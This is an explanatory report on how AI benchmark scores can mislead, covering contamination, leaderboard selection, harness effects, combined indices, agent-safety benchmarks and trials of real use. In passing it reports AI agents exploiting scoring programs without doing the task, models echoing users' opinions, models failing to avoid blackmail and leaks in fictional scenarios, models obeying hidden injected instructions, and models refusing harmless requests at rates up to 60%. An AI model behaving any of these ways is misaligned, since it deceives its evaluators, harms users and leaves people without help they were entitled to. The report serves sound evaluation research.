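AI models made this audit practical, but if several models make the same mistake, they may agree with each other and flag a correct answer as wrong. The human review was meant to catch such cases, but it required mathematicians to check some of the hardest problems ever put in a benchmark.

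### Contamination and selective submission

Even a sound test can give an inflated score if the model's training data included test items or their answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident because developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code. SWE-bench's tasks, for example, came from public software projects.

OpenAI first noticed signs of training-data contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. One of these, a task on the Django software, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning nevertheless included the parameter and said it had appeared around Django 4.1.

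OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task, the original fix and the tests, and it could vary its approach over 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models being questioned reproduced some of the original material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its fix when given little more than the task's ID.

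This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it does not show how much their scores rose as a result. A programmer who knows Django well might also remember what changed in version 4.1 and find that useful at work. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it in training. The audit supports the decision to stop using the benchmark better than it supports any particular estimate of how much scores were inflated.

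Keeping test questions private makes it less likely that models have trained on them. But OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so outsiders have to trust the company not to train on that part. In its audit, OpenAI called for more tests that experts write in private, and acknowledged that these cost much more to make.

Selective submission, in which a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result, can inflate a score without any leak. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some developers could privately test several variants there before a launch and choose which result to publish.

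Suppose a developer submits ten variants of equal quality, and chance moves each rating up or down with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be 31 points too high. A competitor who submits a single model that is 20 points better will on average appear 11 points behind.

If a developer tests ten variants of a model and publishes only the best score, the public cannot adjust that score for luck. Testing several variants is still a reasonable way to develop a model, as long as the developer retests the chosen one on new votes.

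### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. In September 2026 the organisation that runs it published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both came from the same set of environments, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test.

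With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. The way the software handled memory therefore made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

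The right score to use depends on the purpose. Someone whose software preserves the model's reasoning would learn more from the 99.9%, at least about this kind of puzzle. Comparing models from different companies requires common conditions, which is why ARC Prize has a standard harness.

Testing models under the same conditions can still favour one over another. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness held back GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The model scored 7.8% because the harness discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI claimed that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when run with OpenAI's own harness. ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

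Many reports then compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, an apparent gain of 92 points. On the standard harness, the gain was 55 points. TNW admits its launch coverage made this mistake.

Test conditions other than the harness can also differ. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons why Epoch's results differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing time, or the two organisations might have tested the models on different sets of problems.

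### When the ranking survives and when it fails

Scores can be far too low or too high without changing which model comes first. Suppose 30% of a test's tasks are broken and no model can pass them. A model that can solve 80% of the sound tasks will score 56%, and one that can solve 70% will score 49%. Both scores understate the models' ability, but the ranking is still correct.

In *Compass and certificate*, an essay from Stanford's AIMS Lab, Koyejo defends benchmarks by distinguishing two ways to use them. A benchmark used as a compass only has to point in the right direction, while one used as a certificate has to show that a system is good enough for a particular use. Researchers who defend benchmarks and those who criticize them can both be right, because the defenders usually have the compass in mind and the critics usually attack the certificate.

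His main evidence is a 2019 study by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Researchers had tuned their systems on the original tests for years, so the rankings might have reflected mainly familiarity with those images. On the new ImageNet test, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems kept almost exactly the same order. A developer who had used the old test to choose between two systems would usually have chosen the better one.

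The FrontierMath correction had a similar result. Scores rose but rankings stayed broadly the same, according to both Digital Applied and backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of posts that include Epoch AI's. On this view, FrontierMath had still been useful for choosing a model, despite errors in two-fifths of its problems.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right, and generalised accuracy, the share it would get right across the wider population of similar questions. If a model solves 30 of 40 problems, its benchmark accuracy is 75%. As an estimate of generalised accuracy, that figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, even if the 40 problems are a random sample. The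 fall in accuracy in the ImageNet study was in addition to any such margin, because the new images turned out to be harder.

Rankings are most likely to stay correct when errors affect all models alike, and can be wrong when one model benefits more than another. If the weaker model in the earlier example had memorised solutions to half of the broken tasks, it would gain 15 points and score 64%, ahead of the better model's 56%. The order can also change without leaked answers if one developer trains its models for a type of test and another does not. A harness that suits one company's models can have the same effect, as OpenAI claimed in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol.

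Saturation also removes the ranking, because small differences between near-perfect scores are mostly noise. Koyejo cites a finding that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. He also warns that agents can sometimes exploit a scoring program without doing the task. The ImageNet result is weak evidence about these cases, since the new test measured the same construct and had no leaked answers. It shows that a ranking can stay the same under one kind of change, but each benchmark's makers would have to show that theirs does so under others.

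A release decision needs a certificate that the system is ready. Koyejo points out that a development team misled by a benchmark may waste a training run, but if a company releases an unready system because of its score, users bear much of the harm. A business can run a small trial before it commits, but regulators often have to rely on evidence that developers present in advance, and developers have a strong incentive to prepare for whatever test the rules name.

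## What statistical studies find inside combined capability and safety scores

Researchers can examine a combined score by comparing how AI models rank on each of the benchmarks behind it. The rankings are mostly similar, which suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure separate skills. Epoch AI compared the pairs in a set of about 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

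### One factor behind many benchmarks

Principal component analysis measures how strongly benchmark scores correlate across models. The analyst puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. If its weights are all positive, a model gets a high value by doing well across the benchmarks, so researchers usually interpret it as general capability.

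When k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component explains this share of the variation:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The first component explains only 8% of the variation in scores across twelve unrelated benchmarks, but 70% if the benchmarks have a correlation of 0.675 with one another. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports almost the same result for 26 chat models. Its twelve capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, and the first component explained 70.8% of the variation.

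Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained about half of the variance in a more varied set of newer benchmarks. Many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. This may have made the benchmarks correlate more strongly than they would with complete data.

How strongly benchmark scores correlate also depends on which models are compared. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 3 to 12, because both increase with age, but much less so within one school class. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of general ability and a benchmark-specific skill with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 4 across five years of models, two benchmarks will have a correlation of 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If its variance among this month's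 leading models is only 0.25, the correlation will be 0.2. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, since models released years apart will rank in a similar order on almost any test. Customers usually choose among current models, and the general factor explains the smallest share of the differences between those.

Studies have also disagreed about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one.

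One factor may explain so much because a single underlying ability makes models better at everything, or because developers work on many unrelated skills, since customers want them all. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look about the same in both cases. But the difference matters when an index is used to predict performance on a task that no benchmark covers. A high index value is good evidence that the model will do well on that task if there is a single ability, but only if the task is like the ones developers worked on if they improved each skill separately.

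### How the Epoch index is fitted

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes from the start that models differ in a single ability. A model's expected score on a benchmark, 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), depends only on the benchmark's slope α and the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model's expected score is 73% when its capability is 10 points above the difficulty, 88% at 20 points above, and 95% at 30. Raising the expected score from 50% to 51% takes 0.4 points of capability, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes 7, so a few errors in an answer key can hide a large difference between very good models.

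*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The method fits all the values together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Models tested on several benchmarks allow comparisons between models that share none. For example, if B beats A on an easy benchmark and C beats B on a hard one, the fit can place C above A although A and C never took the same test. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version of the method, which builds uncertainty into the estimates.

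The researchers estimated capabilities without using release dates, yet the estimates for the leading models rose fairly steadily over time. This is some evidence that the scale isn't arbitrary.

### What the index preserves and discards

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions of the original scores explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also compared the index with time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%, so combining them improved the predictions. However, both the index and time horizons have risen with each generation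 of models, which accounts for some of the match.

The index mainly leaves out each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better.

Epoch AI found the same pattern after removing the general factor. The second component gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates software and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague who saw these weights identified the pattern as Claude, and the five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models. The component was only slightly larger than expected from random data, and the remaining ones looked like noise. But it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding, which is modest evidence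 that developers improve some skills separately.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices that recover part of this information. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, these indices keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimate a model's capability from its results in one field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored higher in software engineering than overall. Their weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their overall scores.

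A highly specialised model can have a low general value and still be the best choice in its field. The general value also leaves out speed and price, and it depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would roughly double its weight. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far these models trail the leading closed ones.

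*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the leading models' rate of improvement on the index appeared to nearly double in April 2024. When the researchers tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate further.

### When the tests in an index change

Artificial Analysis doesn't fit its index statistically. It chooses the weights, and in 2026 it changed the tests and weights several times. Some models have scores from before and after these changes:

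| Model | Earlier score | Version 4.3, 7 September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (version 4.1, June) | 50 | −10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (version 4.1.1, August) | 51 | −12 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 (version 4.1, June) | 26 | −16 |

The scores fell by different amounts, so the gaps between models changed too. In June, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open-weight model, had 70% of Claude Fable 5's score. In September it had 52%. The two lists of tests below, from Artificial Analysis in June and Artificial Analysis in September, help to explain why:

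| Test | Weight in June | Weight in September |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | 20% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | – | 15% |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | 14% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (office tasks) | – | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 16%, version 2.1 | 10%, version 4.0 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% |
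| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 6% | – |
| CritPt (physics) | 6% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge, two scores) | 12% | 15% |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | – | 10% |
| AA-LCR (long texts) | 6% | 5% |

New or updated tests made up 40% of the September index. The company also corrected some answer keys and adjusted its Elo scales, so these tests were not the only reason for the lower scores.

Changing two tests affected the top of the ranking. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second, with Astra 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later the company moved to the harder Terminal-Bench and replaced the banking tasks with AutomationBench-AA. Fable 5.1 and Astra then tied at 53, and Astra's lead over Sol grew to 6 points. Astra beat Sol by 19.2 percentage points on the new Terminal-Bench, and that margin accounts for 1.9 of the 6 points.

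The company had good reasons for these changes. GPQA no longer separated the best models, and tests with private questions or answers rose from 20% of the index's weight in June to 45% in September, which makes the index harder to game. After a smaller revision in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that rankings remained largely consistent. A large gap between two models will usually remain after a revision, but a gap of a point or two may not, so it is a weak basis for a buyer's decision.

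### Safety scores that track capability

Since general capability explains so much of the variation in capability benchmarks, it may also explain much of the variation in safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues ran the best-known test of this possibility. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability improvement as a safety improvement. They gave each chat model a capability score, which was its value on the first component of the twelve capability benchmarks. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores, with higher safety scores always meaning safer.

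| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

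For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. By this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were almost interchangeable with capability benchmarks. More capable models were better at recognising moral norms but more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, so an average of ETHICS and Sycophancy would have hidden two opposite trends.

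The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, while another assigns 95% and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident by 5 points. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The second model still gets the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.24, because it answers more questions correctly. Across chat models on the same exam, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 0.955 for the Brier score and only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

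A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more pharmacology should recommend fewer dangerous doses, so scores on a good test of dosing safety should rise with medical knowledge. A hospital could reasonably use that test to choose a model. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, though such systems could do more harm if someone misused them. But they object to treating a higher score as proof of progress in safety research. To demonstrate such progress, a developer would have to show that its model is safer than others of similar capability.

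A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, since randomly assigned scores would also be uncorrelated with capability.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

The next step is to find out whether safety scores agree with each other and whether they predict safe behaviour once capability is taken into account. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this in July 2026 for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email and web browsers. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine organisations, all released in 2024 or 2025:

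- R-Judge asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and label each one safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.
- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for a user.

Only five models had results on AgentDojo, too few to draw a conclusion. The other three benchmarks had 18 models in common, whose rankings often differed greatly from one benchmark to another.

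| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best result of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst in this column of R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of this small model's high score may reflect incompetence. The rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

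Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the benchmarks can stand in for the others as "the" safety score. They do not conclude that any of them is invalid, because the benchmarks test different behaviours. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give a related reason for caution about tests that ask a model how it would behave in a described situation. A real agent must pick out the important facts from long streams of messages and files, and it can act on them directly. The two authors consider their evidence preliminary.

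The audit covered just 18 models, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was at least 0.62. After testing the first seven models, the researchers thought they had found a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared once they had tested all 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They ran each model only once per benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all their analyses exploratory.

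Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability by combining each model's scores on two knowledge exams, MMLU and GPQA, and removing the part of each safety score that this combination predicted. After the adjustment, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of jailbreak resistance (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour but not of safety in general. The correlation is also evidence that safety benchmarks can measure something beyond capability.

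Models that scored higher on the same knowledge measure tended to succeed more often at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but to avoid blackmail and leaks less often in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

### How always answering "unsafe" beat five models

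R-Judge contains 571 records, of which 301 (52.7%) are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall, the share of unsafe records that the model identifies.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record "unsafe" identifies all 301 unsafe records, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.527 and its F1 is 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with valid results had lower F1 scores, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

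Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe, shows the fault. The table compares the program with a hypothetical judge that misses half of the unsafe records but rarely labels a safe record unsafe.

| | Always "unsafe" | Invented judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe records caught, out of 301 | 301 | 150 |
| Safe records wrongly flagged, out of 270 | 270 | 27 |
| Precision | 0.53 | 0.85 |
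| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, ranks the two sensibly. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record, and it depends on the mix of records. Always answering "unsafe" would score an F1 of 0.95 if 90% of the records were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were. The real model with the highest specificity, o3-mini, recognised 97% of the safe records, but its F1 was only 0.012 above the program's.

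The scoring formula also affects whether R-Judge seems to track capability. For the same answers, its correlation with MMLU was 0.76 using F1 and 0.71 using balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 using specificity.

### The price of a wrong refusal

A chatbot can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. If a safety score counts only the first error, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Wang and colleagues tested models on both kinds of request. Every model refused at least 83% of the clearly harmful requests, but refusal rates for harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous ranged from 0% to 60%, with Claude 3 Haiku's the highest.

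Combining the two mistakes in one number requires deciding how many wrong refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Suppose two models each get 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Model A answers 2 of the harmful ones and refuses 20 of the harmless ones, while model B answers 10 and refuses 2. If both kinds of request count equally, A scores 89% and B scores 94%. But A gives 8 fewer harmful answers and 18 more wrong refusals than B, so it should rank first if a harmful answer is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

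That trade-off changes when the models are in use, because most people ask harmless questions. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, choosing A means accepting about 2,250 extra wrong refusals for each harmful answer it avoids. This may be well worth accepting if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, and absurd if they concern rude jokes. For this mix of requests, the plain average of the two rates counts one harmful answer the same as 999 wrong refusals, whether or not its makers intended that.

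The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, published in December 2026, was designed to account for both mistakes. Four of its tests are public, and Artificial Analysis wrote a fifth to check whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals. In an index of this kind, the choice of tests and weights determines how much each mistake lowers the score. Suppose an index has five equally weighted tests, and models A and B keep the same rates as before. If three tests cover harmful requests and two cover harmless ones, B leads by 93.2 to 90.8. If four cover harmful requests and one covers harmless ones, A leads by 94.4 to 91.6.

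Artificial Analysis sets another such penalty in AutomationBench-AA, where breaking a guardrail cancels all credit for the task. The model loses nine-tenths of the task's value if it has met nine of ten objectives, and nothing if it has met none.

Refusal counts also contain errors. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* that a label of "refused" or "answered" does not show whether a model was safe, overcautious, incapable or confused about the instruction. For instance, a model asked how a policy would classify a dangerous request might refuse because it mistakes the question for the request itself. Publishing the two error rates separately would not solve this, but it would let buyers decide how much weight to give a wrong refusal, based on who their users are and what could go wrong.

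## Experiments that compare scores with results in use

Researchers can find out which benchmarks come closest to what happens when people use a model by keeping the model fixed and comparing its test scores with a result from outside the tests. Comparing benchmarks with one another does not show this. Some researchers ask experts to review the same output that a test has marked, so that any difference comes from the marking. Others run a randomised trial, which randomly assigns people to do a task with or without the model.

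A trial of this kind measures uplift, the difference a model makes to the person using it:

uplift = result with the model − result without it

A benchmark score measures how well a model works alone. A model that answers 90% of customers' questions correctly is little help to a clerk who already gets 95% right, but it could help a trainee who gets 40% right, if the trainee knows when to trust it.

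A model with a high benchmark score can help people less than expected in a trial because the benchmark measured the wrong thing or because people used the model badly. The trial can also mislead if it had too few participants or if its models are out of date. Distinguishing these explanations matters because a better benchmark would not help users who don't know what to ask.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

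In early 2025, the best AI models could fix between 40% and 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether tools built on such models made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from public software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they could still choose not to use it, but they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

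Fixing the tasks in advance kept extra code from being counted as extra productivity. With AI allowed, the programmers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Measuring productivity by lines of code would therefore have shown a large gain.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively. The programmers misjudged the effect of AI, but they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

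Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the AI's unreliability, the size of the projects and the programmers' familiarity with the code. Programmers who already know where a fault is have less to gain from a tool that must first search a million lines of code to find it.

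Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. The trial was small, however, and the lower end of its confidence interval is close to zero. The 19% slowdown applies to early-2025 tools used by programmers who hardly needed help. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the trial and say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

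### The follow-up that lost its keenest users

METR, which ran the trial, started another in August 2025 with newer tools. It collected more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part before. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now appeared to save time:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
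| Follow-up, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR also considers the data unreliable because programmers chose whether to take part and which tasks to submit. Some declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

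Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The true saving is 24%. If the programmer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will show a saving of only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a saving of about 20%, compared with 6% in METR's overall estimate. Its assumptions about the missing tasks and programmers deliberately favoured large gains.

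The first trial may have had a milder version of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. Timing tasks has also become harder, because some programmers now work on something else while several AI agents run.

Surveys are cheaper than trials, but the false impression of a 20% time saving in the earlier trial is a reason to treat survey answers with caution. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do some work that people would otherwise have skipped, such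 as building an interactive dashboard for a dataset. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR was able to inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

### Code that passes its tests and fails review

The trial cannot show how much of the gap between benchmark scores and productivity came from how benchmarks grade code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects without human help. It passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then read 15 of its solutions, each for a different task, and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project without changes.

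Four of the 15 solutions had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such a solution, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on their tasks. A solution that is unfit to merge can therefore still save work if the reviewer finds its faults quickly. The estimates are rough because the reviewers did not maintain the projects and 15 of the 18 tasks came from a single project with strict standards.

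METR (2026) then repeated the comparison with four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below test scores on average. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the reported problem. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality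 code than the Anthropic models, a difference that a test of whether the code runs correctly would miss.

The users' skill cannot explain this gap, because the tests were run on the same patches that the maintainers reviewed. The tests check less than a maintainer does. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review, and METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the faults. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

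METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The true number may be higher, because OpenAI found overly strict tests in its audits. Counting more of the failed patches as acceptable would narrow the gap.

The study provides much weaker evidence about the rate of progress. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. SWE-bench Verified scores were probably too optimistic as estimates of how much of an agent's code a project would accept, but they may not have been far wrong about whether agents were improving.

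### What gets lost between a patient and a chatbot

A language model's medical knowledge is easier to test than its ability to advise a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a trial run from Oxford with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios describing someone with a common illness. They had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

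The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
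|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models, enough to raise a 33% chance to 46%. The groups did not differ significantly in deciding what to do next. Even without participants, the models did worse on this question than on naming conditions, with 56.3% correct on average, and no group of participants using them exceeded 44.2%.

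In about three cases in ten, the model never mentioned a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

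An even larger share went wrong after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

Conventional tests did not predict these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded with the matching scenario. Across models and scenarios, the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated, so a health service could not have used the exam scores to identify the scenarios where patients were likely to go wrong.

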